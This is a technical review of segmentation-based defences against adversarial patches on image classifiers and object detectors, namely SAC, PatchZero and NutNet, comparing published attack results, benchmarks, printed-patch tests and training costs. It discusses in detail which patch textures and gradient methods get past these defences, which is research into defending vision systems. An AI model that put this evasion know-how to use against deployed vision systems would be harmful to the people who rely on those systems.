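A better inner attack can partly make up for having few training steps. When Gu and colleagues trained with SegPGD instead of PGD, the Cityscapes score after a 100-step attack rose from 4.0 to 13.0 for 3-step training, but only from 22.8 to 23.1 for 7-step training. SAC already uses 200 steps, so reweighting its pixels may help less than the 3-step result suggests. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

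Newer work still reports gains from both changing the training attack and running it for more steps. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) compares training attacks on PASCAL VOC. Its own attack raised the average score across several test attacks from 28.7 to 30.9 with 3 attack steps in training, and from 31.5 to 34.0 with 7. Going from 3 to 7 steps raised the score slightly more than switching to the new attack did.

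All of these networks had to assign each pixel one of many classes, and the attacks on them made faint changes to the whole image. A patch segmenter has an easier task because it only has to recognise one kind of region, but its attacker can choose any colours within that region. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so these results are a reason to test patch segmenters with long attacks, not a prediction of the outcome.

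*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest recent case to a patch segmenter, an anomaly detector that marks damaged or unusual regions in industrial and medical images. The researchers trained it with 10-step attacks and tested it with 1,000-step attacks, again using faint changes to the whole image. On the industrial dataset MVTec AD, its score for locating anomalies, where 50 is chance, fell from 92.7 on clean images to 73.8 under the 1,000-step attack. It scored 74.6 under SegPGD and 71.3 under Croce and colleagues' combination of attacks. A network trained on short attacks can therefore keep much of its ability to mark regions under an attack 100 times as long. But the main results compare the long attack only with clean images, so they don't show how much of the 19-point loss a 10-step attack would have caused.

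In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), more optimisation iterations consistently strengthened patches against YOLOv5 on INRIA. The detector had no segmenter in front of it, so the result doesn't test masking, but it suggests that a 30-step test is short by current standards.

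## Attacks that know the defence: the developers' own tests

An attacker who has the segmenter's weights can use them to shape the patch. To measure how much this helps, Liu and colleagues (SAC) and Xu and colleagues (PatchZero) each attacked their own defence in two ways, with gradients from the downstream model alone and with gradients through the whole pipeline. The pipeline attack lowered SAC's scores by at most about two points more than the downstream-only attack did, and PatchZero's by 6 to 20 points more. Chiang and colleagues used only pipeline attacks in their main tests of APM, so APM has no comparable figure.

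### What the attacker gains from the segmenter's gradients

The SAC scores below are mAP. The last column gives the extra loss as a share of SAC's improvement over no defence under the downstream-only attack.

| Dataset and patch size | No defence | SAC, downstream-only attack | SAC, pipeline attack | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO, 75×75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 8% |
| COCO, 100×100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 3% |
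| COCO, 125×125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 5% |
| xView, 50×50 | 8.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 5% |
| xView, 75×75 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 4% |
| xView, 100×100 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 6% |

Some of these drops are hard to tell from noise. With 75×75 patches on xView, SAC lost 0.6 points, while the standard deviations across patch locations were 1.2 and 0.9.

Simpler defences did far worse when the attacker knew about them. With 100×100 patches on COCO, scores fell from 37.2 to 18.0 for JPEG compression and from 38.1 to 17.5 for a smoothing filter. Both final scores were slightly below the adversarially trained detector's 18.6.

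PatchZero's results vary more. In the next table, the budget is the most the attacker may change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for ImageNet and RESISC-45, a set of satellite images sorted into 45 kinds of scene, are accuracies. Those for PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with 20 object categories, are average precision on the stricter scale.

| Dataset | Attack and budget | No defence | PatchZero, downstream-only | PatchZero, pipeline | True-mask ceiling | Share of the gain lost |
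|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | PGD, 1.0 | 14.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 | 81.4 | 33% |
| ImageNet | AutoPGD, 0.3 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 81.3 | 10% |
| RESISC-45 | PGD, 1.0 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 7% |
| RESISC-45 | AutoPGD, 0.3 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 10% |
| VOC | PGD, 0.3 | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 18% |

The VOC test is closest to SAC's. At the overlap of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues use, PatchZero fell from 66.1 to 60.0, losing 11% of its gain, still a larger share than SAC lost in any of its six tests.

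Xu and colleagues point out that PatchZero under pipeline attack falls further below the true-mask ceiling on ImageNet than on RESISC-45. They think this is probably because ImageNet's images are more varied. Under PGD, the gap to the ceiling is 26 points on ImageNet and 7 on RESISC-45, but under AutoPGD the gaps are nearly the same, at 11.3 and 10.8 points.

PatchZero keeps a clear lead over adversarial training even after these losses. On RESISC-45, an adversarially trained classifier scored 71.8% under PGD and 67.2% under AutoPGD, about nine points below PatchZero under pipeline attack. The comparison is fair because that classifier has no segmenter, so the attacker already has all the relevant gradients. The comparison with JPEG compression on VOC is less fair, because JPEG scored 30.0 against patches made without accounting for the compression. On COCO, JPEG's score halved when the attacker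 did account for it.

On UCF101, a dataset of short clips of human actions, Xu and colleagues ran only the pipeline attack against PatchZero. Under PGD, PatchZero scored 81.7% with patches covering 5% of the frame and 82.7% with patches covering 10%. Under AutoPGD, it scored 73.3% and 76.2%. The ceilings, obtained with the true masks, were 91.6% and 93.1%. The test used 202 videos, so each video accounts for about half a point and the higher PGD score with larger patches reflects a difference of two videos. The standard error is close to three points.

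### Limits of the PatchZero tests

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can turn a black pixel dark grey but not white, a limit that a printed sticker doesn't have. An unrestricted attacker could also use any patch the smaller budget allows, so the VOC and AutoPGD scores are upper bounds on PatchZero's score against the best unrestricted attack. The VOC attack was also coarse. It moved in steps of 0.1, so a pixel that started at its original value could take only about seven levels in each colour channel.

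The RESISC-45 results show that a larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. PGD could use any colour and left PatchZero at 81.2%, while AutoPGD, limited to 0.3, reduced it to 76.4%. PGD must have missed better patches within its budget. On ImageNet the order is reversed, so neither attack alone is a reliable measure. Running both with the full budget, and counting an image as correct only if it survives both, would give a stricter score.

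Xu and colleagues used the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set for their ImageNet experiments, but don't say whether they split them into training and test images. If the segmenter was tested on images it had trained on, it may have learned the textures of those backgrounds, which would make any patch easier to find. New patches at random locations would limit this advantage, since the segmenter couldn't memorise the patches. The paper doesn't report a split for RESISC-45 either.

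The two ImageNet scores under PGD, 75.6% and 55.5%, may also come from different segmenters. Another version of the paper, *Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), attributes the 75.6% to a segmenter trained on downstream-only patches, while the published version attributes it to one trained on pipeline attacks. The clean accuracies listed beside the two scores differ slightly, at 81.47% and 81.48%, although a single segmenter tested twice on the same clean images should give the same figure.

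If the segmenters differ, the 20-point gap mixes the effects of the attack and the training. A segmenter trained only on downstream-only patches would probably have fallen below 55.5%. The earlier sign that stage 2 makes PatchZero slightly worse against simple attacks also depends on the published version being right that the segmenters differ.

### How 1% of the patch can cost nine points

On RESISC-45, the segmenter's recall (the share of patch pixels it flags) was 99.8% under downstream-only AutoPGD and 98.8% under pipeline AutoPGD. Accuracy fell much more, from 85.0% to 76.4%. The share of flagged pixels that belonged to a patch stayed at 99.1%, so extra false masking doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

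A patch covering 9% of a 256×256 image is about 77 pixels on each side, or roughly 5,900 pixels. One percent of that is 59 pixels, less than one row of the patch. That seems too few to change the classifier's prediction in so many images.

But the 59 missed pixels are an average, and they need not be spread evenly across the images. If the segmenter missed the whole patch in 1% of the images and did as well as before on the rest, recall would fall by one point, but accuracy could fall by at most one point. For accuracy to fall by 8.6 points, the extra misses must affect at least 8.6% of the images, if each new error needs newly exposed pixels. If only those images shared the missed pixels, each would have about 690, or 12% of the patch. That is enough for a border two to three pixels wide around the whole patch, or a 26×26 hole.

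The pixels that a pipeline attack leaves exposed are also unusually harmful, because the attack optimises them to fool the classifier. When the attacker ignores the segmenter, the exposed pixels are whatever the segmenter happens to miss. Recall counts every patch pixel equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Zheng and colleagues likewise found, in their benchmark of eleven defences, that accuracy in locating patches poorly predicted how well a defence worked.

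*RADAP* provides separate evidence that borders matter. Its training loss gives extra weight to pixels at the edge of the true mask. By the published formula, a pixel on a straight edge counts about 55 times as much as one in the interior. For a segmenter trained on rectangular patches and tested on irregular ones, this weighting alone raised face-recognition accuracy from 65.9% to 77.6%. The gain almost disappeared when the training patches also had irregular shapes (78.8% to 78.9%), so edge errors seem to reduce accuracy mainly when patches have outlines unlike those used in training.

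The border explanation is uncertain because PatchZero enlarges its mask by a few pixels before filling it, which should close a gap two or three pixels wide. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they measured recall before or after this step. If they measured it before, the final mask should already cover most thin borders, and larger holes or missed corners would be a better explanation. Measuring recall on the final mask for each image would show which explanation is right.

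### Did SAC face a weak attack?

SAC's thresholds and its search over the tolerance *γ* block gradients, so its small losses could be due to either a poor pipeline attack or a robust segmenter.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of getting gradients through shape completion. The simplest used the straight-through estimator at each threshold and ignored the search over *γ*. The second replaced the search with a version that could pass gradients. The third used LogSumExp, a smooth approximation to the maximum, so that the gradient would reach only the candidate squares that caused a pixel to be masked.

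Liu and colleagues compared the three attacks on 200 xView validation images, using 48 settings of the *γ* search and three patch sizes, giving 144 comparisons for each alternative. The differentiable search beat the simplest attack in only 8 of them, by no more than 0.9 points. LogSumExp beat it in 3, by no more than 0.3 points. They suggest that LogSumExp did worse because it is inexact, so the attacker was optimising against a slightly different defence from the real one.

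This is a reasonable search for a stronger attack, but all three methods use the identity to approximate the gradient of the segmenter's own threshold, which is the disputed step. Xu and colleagues write that they believe SAC's identity gradient "is weaker than our Sigmoid BPDA gradient estimation". They didn't test this because SAC's code had not been released when they were working.

The two estimates are closer than the disagreement suggests. A stand-in for the threshold determines how much weight the attacker's gradient gives to a small change in *p*, the segmenter's output at a pixel. The weight is always 1 for the identity and equals the slope at *p* for a sigmoid *σ*. The following values are calculated from the formulas, and the steep sigmoid is an invented example.

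| Stand-in for the threshold | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *σ*(*p*) | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Steep sigmoid, *σ*(20(*p* − 0.5)) | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

*RADAP* applies a sigmoid directly to the segmenter's output, as in the middle row. The sigmoid's slope barely changes between 0 and 1, so it works almost like the identity multiplied by about 0.2. Because PGD uses only the gradient's signs, this constant factor has no effect at pixels the segmenter has already masked. At visible pixels, the identity gives four to five times as much weight as the sigmoid to changing the mask, relative to fooling the downstream model directly. Either balance could be better.

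Xu and colleagues might instead apply the sigmoid to the segmenter's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. If the segmenter uses a logistic function for that conversion, the sigmoid gives *p* itself, and the gradient is exactly the same as that of SAC's straight-through estimator. So there is little theoretical reason to think that SAC's gradient is much weaker, unless PatchZero's sigmoid is steep, which would concentrate nearly all the gradient on pixels close to the threshold.

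SAC's ablation supports the same conclusion. With a segmenter trained only on fixed patches, the straight-through attack lowered the COCO score almost to the undefended level, so the gradient estimate was good enough to defeat a U-Net without self-adversarial training. The estimate could still fail on a U-Net with that training, for instance if the training had pushed the outputs so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients vanished.

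*Embodied Active Defense* (2024), a paper by other researchers, describes adaptive attacks on both SAC and PatchZero that use straight-through gradients, treating the thresholds as the identity in the backward pass. It cautions that attacking a complicated defence end to end is not always most effective, and also reports separate attacks on the components of its own system.

### Evidence that stronger patches exist

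Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that SAC's scores are close to the worst case. They trained SAC on patches with the full budget of 1.0, then tested it on xView with smaller budgets, using 200 steps each time. SAC still did much better than the undefended detector, but its score got worse as the budget shrank. They explain that the patches became too faint for the segmenter to find easily.

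That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the xView scores of 22 to 24 mAP overstate SAC's robustness to an ideal attacker, whichever stand-in for the threshold is better. An attacker with the full budget can also choose a faint patch, so if faint patches do more damage to SAC, the best full-budget attack must do at least as much damage. The attack in the main tests did not find those patches.

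Faint patches also affect the detector less, which limits how far this can go. But PatchZero has a related weakness. In one of Xu and colleagues' failure cases, its segmenter missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

Several tests would show how much of SAC's apparent robustness is real:

- Start the full-budget attack from the most damaging faint patch instead of from the usual starting point, and keep the best patch found. The result can't be weaker than the small-budget attack, and it needs no new method.
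- Attack the same trained SAC with both stand-ins, at the same locations and for the same number of steps, and count the worse result for each image. This would settle the dispute directly.
- Run a mask-loss attack on the finished segmenter and report how much of the mask survives. If most of the mask disappears, the segmenter is easy to fool and the pipeline attack was probably failing to combine its two aims.
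- Try a search that uses no gradients. If it finds more damaging patches than PGD does, the gradients are misleading.

The small losses would be much more convincing if attacks failed to break SAC in all four. Liu and colleagues did vary the optimiser, and SAC kept more than 40 mAP on COCO and 21 on xView under DPatch and MIM. Those attacks help test whether the results depend on PGD's update rule, but like PGD they rely on gradients through the defence. Zheng and colleagues found, in a benchmark that includes SAC, that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences.

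### Which attack to use in training

The test described earlier, in which Xu and colleagues compared AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner training, also included a segmenter trained on plain PGD. The full results below are again ImageNet accuracies under downstream-only attacks.

| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoPGD | Tested on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 81.1 | 80.2 | 71.7 |
| AutoPGD | 81.1 | 81.1 | 67.0 |
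| Carlini–Wagner | 80.7 | 80.7 | 77.4 |

Training on Carlini–Wagner patches lowers performance against the other two attacks by at most 0.4 points. It improves performance against Carlini–Wagner patches by 5.7 points compared with training on PGD, and by 10.4 points compared with training on AutoPGD.

Of the three attacks, Carlini–Wagner does the least damage to an undefended classifier, leaving it with 49.6% accuracy, far more than PGD or AutoPGD leaves. Xu and colleagues think PGD and AutoPGD are easier to detect because they produce high pixel values and patterns unlike those in natural images. A developer choosing an inner attack should therefore consider how hard its patches are to segment, as well as how much harm they do.

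This is mildly encouraging for SAC's mask-loss attack, which optimises patches to be as hard to segment as possible. The analogy is imperfect because Carlini–Wagner patches are faint in general, while a mask-loss attack exploits the weaknesses of one segmenter.

Training on a mixture of attacks seems to leave a segmenter weaker against Carlini–Wagner. In the alternative version of the paper, a segmenter trained on all three attacks scored 80.7% against PGD and 80.9% against AutoPGD, but 71.0% against Carlini–Wagner, six points below the segmenter trained on Carlini–Wagner alone. It may have had too much training on the easier patches and too little on the harder, subtler ones, so a mixture should probably contain more of the subtle patches.

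None of these scores measures robustness to a pipeline attack. Xu and colleagues report no pipeline result for Carlini–Wagner patches, although PatchZero handles these patches worst when the attacker ignores the segmenter. Training stage 2 with a Carlini–Wagner inner attack, and then running full-budget PGD through the pipeline, would show whether the advantage holds against an attacker who knows the defence.

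## Independent benchmarks, unfamiliar patches and printed patches

Liu and colleagues trained and tested SAC's segmenter on patches made in much the same way, each tailored to one image by small gradient steps. When other researchers tested it on patches from different attacks, it did much worse.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is the largest of these outside tests, covering eleven defences, thirteen attacks and eleven object detectors. Of SAC, PatchZero and APM, it includes only SAC, as do most other outside tests. Two exceptions are *Embodied Active Defense* and *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, which use both SAC and PatchZero as baselines. In the driving simulator used in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, retrained versions of SAC and PatchZero missed a mosaic camouflage, as described earlier.

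### How the benchmark works

Zheng and colleagues resized or padded 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO to 416×416 pixels. Most of their attacks are hiding attacks, which try to stop the detector from detecting people, and these place a patch on every labelled person. The patches are universal, meaning that the attacker optimises one pattern over many images and then uses it on every image. The combinations of attack and detector gave 94 patches and 94,000 patched images.

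In the main test, the attacker knows the detector but ignores the defence. Zheng and colleagues ran SAC with its released weights and settings. The scores below are average precision (AP) for the "person" class at an overlap of 0.5. The last column gives the lowest score across all detectors and attacks in this test.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NutNet | regions that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.5 | 55.8 |
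| PAD | regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | patches, using a detector trained on them | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | patches, using its U-Net | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | regions of high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
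| DIFFender | patches, using an image-generating diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

SAC comes sixth of the nine defences. Zheng and colleagues tested the other two separately because they give formal guarantees under strict assumptions about the attacker. SAC is the fastest of the nine, while PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live uses.

LGS scores more than ten points higher than SAC, although SAC beat it easily in Liu and colleagues' tests. One reason may be that Zheng and colleagues made LGS blank out the regions it finds instead of smoothing them. Another may be that the attacker in this test ignores the defence, since LGS does badly against attackers who take it into account.

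SAC was pre-trained on patches made with Faster R-CNN, but it did no better with that detector than with some others. It averaged 65.8 with Faster R-CNN, 67.4 with the related Mask R-CNN and 72.9 with YOLOv3. This fits Liu and colleagues' claim that one segmenter can serve many detectors.

### How much SAC improves the score

SAC's real gain on the benchmark is probably much smaller than the doubling in the listed mean scores, from 30.7 without a defence to 60.9 with SAC. Zheng and colleagues also give separate scores for five of the attacks, which average 51.9 without a defence and 61.0 with SAC. The SAC average agrees with the listed mean, but the undefended average is 21 points higher than the listed one.

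The other attacks can't plausibly explain this difference. Eight attacks covered all eleven detectors, and even if the undefended detectors had scored zero on the remaining three attacks, their average over all eight would be above 32.

A likely explanation is that the 30.7 averages each detector's score under its most damaging patch. Each of the eleven detectors has a lower undefended score than its lowest score with SAC. Comparing the two gives SAC an average gain of about 11 points, and the five separately reported attacks give about 9, both of which are better estimates than 30.

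SAC scored even lower in the benchmark against the AdvCloak attack, at 4.2 compared with the 20.6 in the table. Zheng and colleagues report the AdvCloak result separately.

### Which patches SAC misses

The results for individual attacks show where SAC performs poorly. Mask overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, as with boxes, calculated from pixels pooled over all images.

| Attack | AP without defence | AP with SAC | Mask overlap |
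|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 21.2% |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 20.9% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 31.8% |
| GNAP (picture of a dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.07% |
| DM-NAP (picture of a Pomeranian) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 1.3% |

GNAP and DM-NAP are naturalistic attacks, which search for an ordinary-looking picture that also fools the detector. SAC almost completely fails to find these patches, but the practical damage is limited because they are weak and the undefended detectors still score above 70. SAC's masks also overlap poorly with T-SEA and AdvPatch patches, which is more worrying because these patches are not disguised as ordinary pictures, do much more harm, and were made without any attempt to evade SAC.

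Low overlap can mean that a mask misses most of the patch, or that it covers the whole patch and a lot of background. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers 2,000 of them and no background has an overlap of 20% and leaves most of the patch in the image. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 40,000 pixels of background has the same overlap but removes the patch completely.

Zheng and colleagues observed that SAC tends to produce small masks that stay within the patch, so its errors are mostly missed patch pixels. NutNet more often marks background as patch. Against T-SEA, NutNet's overlap is 18.1%, slightly lower than SAC's, but its AP is 68.0, about 19 points higher.

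Other studies also find that SAC is weak against patches that don't look like noise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) found that SAC gave no improvement against natural-looking patches made with a diffusion model, and suggests that SAC's training on noise-like patches may be the reason. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) reports that low-visibility patches against an image classifier succeeded 100% of the time despite SAC.

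SAC's main difficulty seems to be with unfamiliar textures rather than unfamiliar shapes. After training only on squares, it remained robust when Liu and colleagues tested it on rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses. In the benchmark, SAC scored 52.4 against a dog-shaped patch and 54.2 against cartoon-patterned ones, compared with 48.9 against a square T-SEA patch. The benchmark patches differ in strength as well as shape, so this comparison is rough.

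Zheng and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, in which a patch on an empty scene makes the detector report a person. Here a lower AP means a better defence. On YOLOv2, the detector the patch had been optimised against, SAC reduced AP from 35.4 to 18.2. On the other five detectors, where the patch was already weaker, SAC changed AP by between −4.4 and +4.0 points. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six.

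### Why the results differ from SAC's own tests

Liu and colleagues argue that their tailored attack is strictly stronger than a universal one. They are right in theory if both attacks use the same number and placement of patches, because an attacker who tailors patches can always choose the universal one.

In practice, the attacker has to find that patch. Liu and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps on each image, without a smoothness term. Universal attacks average gradients over many images and often include such a term, which leads the search to different textures. If those textures are harder for SAC to detect, the tailored attack missed patches it was allowed to use. This fits the earlier evidence that faint patches can do more damage to SAC than the ones PGD found with the full budget.

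The benchmark differs from SAC's tests in several other ways, which could also explain some of the gap:

- **Number of patches.** Liu and colleagues used one patch per image, and shape completion can fail when there are several. However, when Zheng and colleagues went from one T-SEA patch to three, SAC's score fell from 61.9 to 57.3 on YOLOv3 and from 67.4 to 61.4 on Faster R-CNN. The undefended detectors lost slightly more, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.
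- **Patch size.** SAC trained on 100×100 patches in 500×500 images. A distant person in a 416×416 image carries a much smaller patch. SAC's mask overlap is higher when pixels are pooled than when each image counts equally, which suggests that it finds large patches more reliably.
- **Placement.** A patch on a person lowers the true-mask ceiling by hiding part of that person. But NutNet averaged 76.5 on the same images, so this can't account for most of SAC's errors.

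A direct test would run Liu and colleagues' tailored attack on the benchmark's images, with the same patch sizes and positions. If SAC did well, the texture of the universal patches would be the main problem. If it did badly, the image size and placement would matter more.

### The adaptive attack

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, and describe SAC as "easily bypassed". They show the results in a chart but give no scores for SAC in the text. They say their attack on SAC replicates the one in the SAC paper, which uses straight-through gradients. In Liu and colleagues' tests, that attack did only slightly more damage than one that ignored the segmenter.

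The gradient method is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that SAC's masks already miss most of a typical T-SEA patch, so the attacker has less left to evade. Optimising one patch over many images may also involve far more updates than the 200 in SAC's tests, which would fit the earlier concern that those tests were too short.

The benchmark's ranking of defences under adaptive attacks is less informative than its finding that SAC fails. Zheng and colleagues consider PAD relatively robust, partly because its large segmentation model makes it hard to optimise an attack. They couldn't get gradients through that model, so they made patches that blended into their surroundings. But Athalye and colleagues found that missing gradients don't show that a defence is robust. SAC's failure is more convincing evidence because its U-Net is easy to differentiate.

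### Retraining on a wider range of patches

If unfamiliar textures are the problem, a segmenter trained on more varied patches should do better. Zheng and colleagues tested this by retraining SAC on their own dataset, leaving out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt.

| Attack | In the retraining data | Released SAC (AP) | Retrained SAC (AP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | yes | 51.8 | 71.6 |
| TC-EGA | yes | 58.2 | 71.4 |
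| AdvPatch | yes | 56.5 | 73.3 |
| GNAP | yes | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| DM-NAP | yes | 68.5 | 76.5 |
| AdvCloak | no | 4.2 | 71.3 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.3 | 64.5 |

The gains on the first five attacks may be partly due to memorization. The training set contains 56,400 images and the test set 37,600, which is exactly 600 and 400 for each of the 94 patches, so the retrained segmenter was probably trained on the same patches it was tested on, but on different people.

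AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are therefore the better test, and SAC improves by 67 and 30 points on them. But the sample is small: two AdvCloak patches and one AdvTshirt patch. These patches are also not completely unfamiliar, because they attack YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 and the retraining data include many other patches made against those detectors.

Training on GAP, a smaller dataset with 25 kinds of patch and 9,266 images, gave some of the same benefit. SAC scored 63.2 on AdvCloak and 45.1 on AdvTshirt. It achieved most of the larger dataset's gain on AdvCloak but only about a third on AdvTshirt. Ad-YOLO improved by only four points on AdvCloak with the larger dataset, so varied data don't help every defence equally.

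Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they repeated self-adversarial training. If they trained only on the fixed images, varied data were enough to produce these gains without an inner attack. The gains might then be fragile, because SAC's segmenter offered little protection under pipeline attack when Liu and colleagues trained it only on fixed patches. If they did repeat self-adversarial training, the experiment shows that its success depends on the patches used to train the segmenter beforehand. An adaptive attack would help to show whether the gains survive an attacker who knows about the retrained segmenter, but Zheng and colleagues report none.

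### Does SAC recognise "patch-like" areas?

The benchmark is strong evidence against a literal reading of Liu and colleagues' claim that self-adversarial training helps the segmenter detect any "patch-like" area. The released segmenter missed nearly all the pixels in the dog pictures and most of the pixels in several noisier patches. When retrained, the same kind of network learned to handle many of these patches.

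Self-adversarial training greatly improved SAC against tailored PGD patches on COCO, and it may still have helped against universal ones. The outside tests don't show how much it contributed, because they measure the finished defence and nobody seems to have run the benchmark on SAC's segmenter before and after that step. If the weights from before self-adversarial training still exist, the comparison would need no new training.

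SAC's objective allows the inner attack to produce a dog picture, since the patch can take any pixel values. But PGD changes individual pixels in small steps, and a recognisable dog is very different from the patches it usually finds. One possible improvement would be to start some inner attacks from naturalistic patches and the rest from noise, so that the segmenter would train on re-optimised patches with a wider range of textures.

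Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, propose NutNet, a defence trained without adversarial patches. NutNet splits the image into blocks and passes each through a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They train the autoencoder only on clean images and deliberately limit its ability to reconstruct anything else. A block that it rebuilds badly probably contains a patch.

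They argue that SAC, APM and PatchZero depend on the types of patch they have learned, and may do poorly on others. They describe the training data as pre-generated patches, which overlooks the inner attack. The benchmark results nevertheless support their conclusion for SAC. NutNet had the best mean and the best worst case in the main test, so a defence can handle unfamiliar patches well without self-adversarial training, although NutNet tends to mark background as patch.

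### A 2026 test with a hardened detector

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) also tested SAC's released weights in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They used universal attacks on person detection with two versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained normally and the other adversarially trained against faint changes to the whole image. The AdvPatch attack imitates a patch on cardboard, AdvTshirt imitates a patch on a deforming shirt, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover all of a person's clothing.

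| Attack | Standard detector | Standard detector with SAC | Hardened detector | Hardened detector with SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPatch | 37.0 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.9 | 35.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| AdvTexture | 0.2 | 0.3 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| AdvCaT | 0.3 | 0.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |

With the standard detector, SAC adds 21 to 27 points against patches but gives no useful improvement against clothing textures. The texture result reflects SAC's design, since its shape completion assumes a square patch of at most 125×125 pixels.

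With the hardened detector, SAC doesn't help against patches either. The AdvPatch scores with and without SAC agree to two decimal places, so it probably left nearly all the patches unmasked. Zhang and colleagues found that patches optimised against the hardened detector have stronger contrast, including at coarse scales. SAC was pre-trained on patches from attacks on an ordinary detector, so these higher-contrast patches may be another unfamiliar texture.

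A developer therefore can't assume that SAC's gains add to those from adversarial training. Another defence, NAPGuard, which trains on a varied set of patches, did add to them, raising the hardened detector's AdvPatch score from 55.5 to 82.1.

The attack on SAC was probably weaker than it could have been. Zhang and colleagues describe it as adaptive, but they used the identity function to approximate the preprocessing defences, apparently including all of SAC. The identity function is a poor approximation of a patch remover, as explained earlier. An attack through the segmenter might reduce the 57.7 further.

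Some of the undefended scores may also be unreliable. Under the AdvTshirt attack, a hardened YOLOv8 scored 43.5 without SAC and 22.2 with it, and most of the other defences produced a similar drop. It seems more likely that the attack on the undefended detector produced only a weak patch than that all these defences are harmful. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is also the more neutral comparison, because they had no defence to promote, whereas Zhang and colleagues were testing their own.

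### Printed patches and clothing

A printed patch has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, which usually makes it weaker than a digital one. Several physical tests involve trained segmenters, but they provide little evidence about self-adversarial training.

The best-known result comes from APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of sixty printed patches. Each patch is designed to make a detector report a particular object that isn't there. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports that object with confidence above 0.30 and its box overlaps the patch by at least 0.10. SAC reduced the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

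For this test, Liu and colleagues replaced the segmenter from the COCO experiments with a wider U-Net, which they trained for 100 epochs on 742 of the photographs, using hand-drawn masks. They describe no self-adversarial step in this training. The result supports training a segmenter on photographs of real patches, but it isn't evidence for the inner attack.

The test also used only 138 photographs of six patches, so the two rates correspond to 11 successful attacks without SAC and 3 with it. The six patches were not in the training photographs, which makes the test fairer, but several photographs of the same patch are not independent trials. The patches had also been made for other detectors, and more than nine in ten attacks failed even without a defence.

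Chiang and colleagues ran a small, qualitative test of APM with a printed patch. It shows that a segmenter trained on digital patches can work on a printed one, but not how often it does.

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger test, with 30 patches and 540 frames from a phone camera, at several distances, angles and light levels. The patches did less damage from farther away. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight on, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well in this one too. PAD was an exception, because it often mistook people for patches. If the pattern holds for SAC, its digital results are a reasonable guide to how it would rank among defences against printed patches.

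Zhang and colleagues report separate scores for SAC on recordings of people wearing adversarial clothes, with 192 frames from six videos in each test. With a standard Faster R-CNN, SAC raised AP from 0.2 to 60.8 against AdvTexture, but AP was only 5.9 against AdvCaT, which imitates camouflage. The clothes had been designed to fool the undefended detector, not to evade SAC. In the digital test, where the attacker did take SAC into account, AP against AdvTexture was 0.3. Without a segmenter, the hardened detector scored 99.0 and 100 on the recordings, but the clothes had not been designed against it either.

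## The costs: training effort and false masking

Self-adversarial training takes extra computing time because an attack must run before every weight update. The segmenter may also learn to blank out harmless parts of ordinary images, which lowers the downstream model's score even when nobody is attacking it.

### SAC's training time

Liu and colleagues trained SAC's segmenter and an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on a server with ten GeForce RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. The table converts the training times to GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour).

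| | COCO | xView |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAC, pre-training on fixed patches | 3 | 3 |
| SAC, one self-adversarial epoch | 80 | 40 |
| Detector, one adversarial epoch | 320 | 120 |
| Detector, all ten epochs | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| SAC, per attack step in one epoch | 0.4 | 0.2 |
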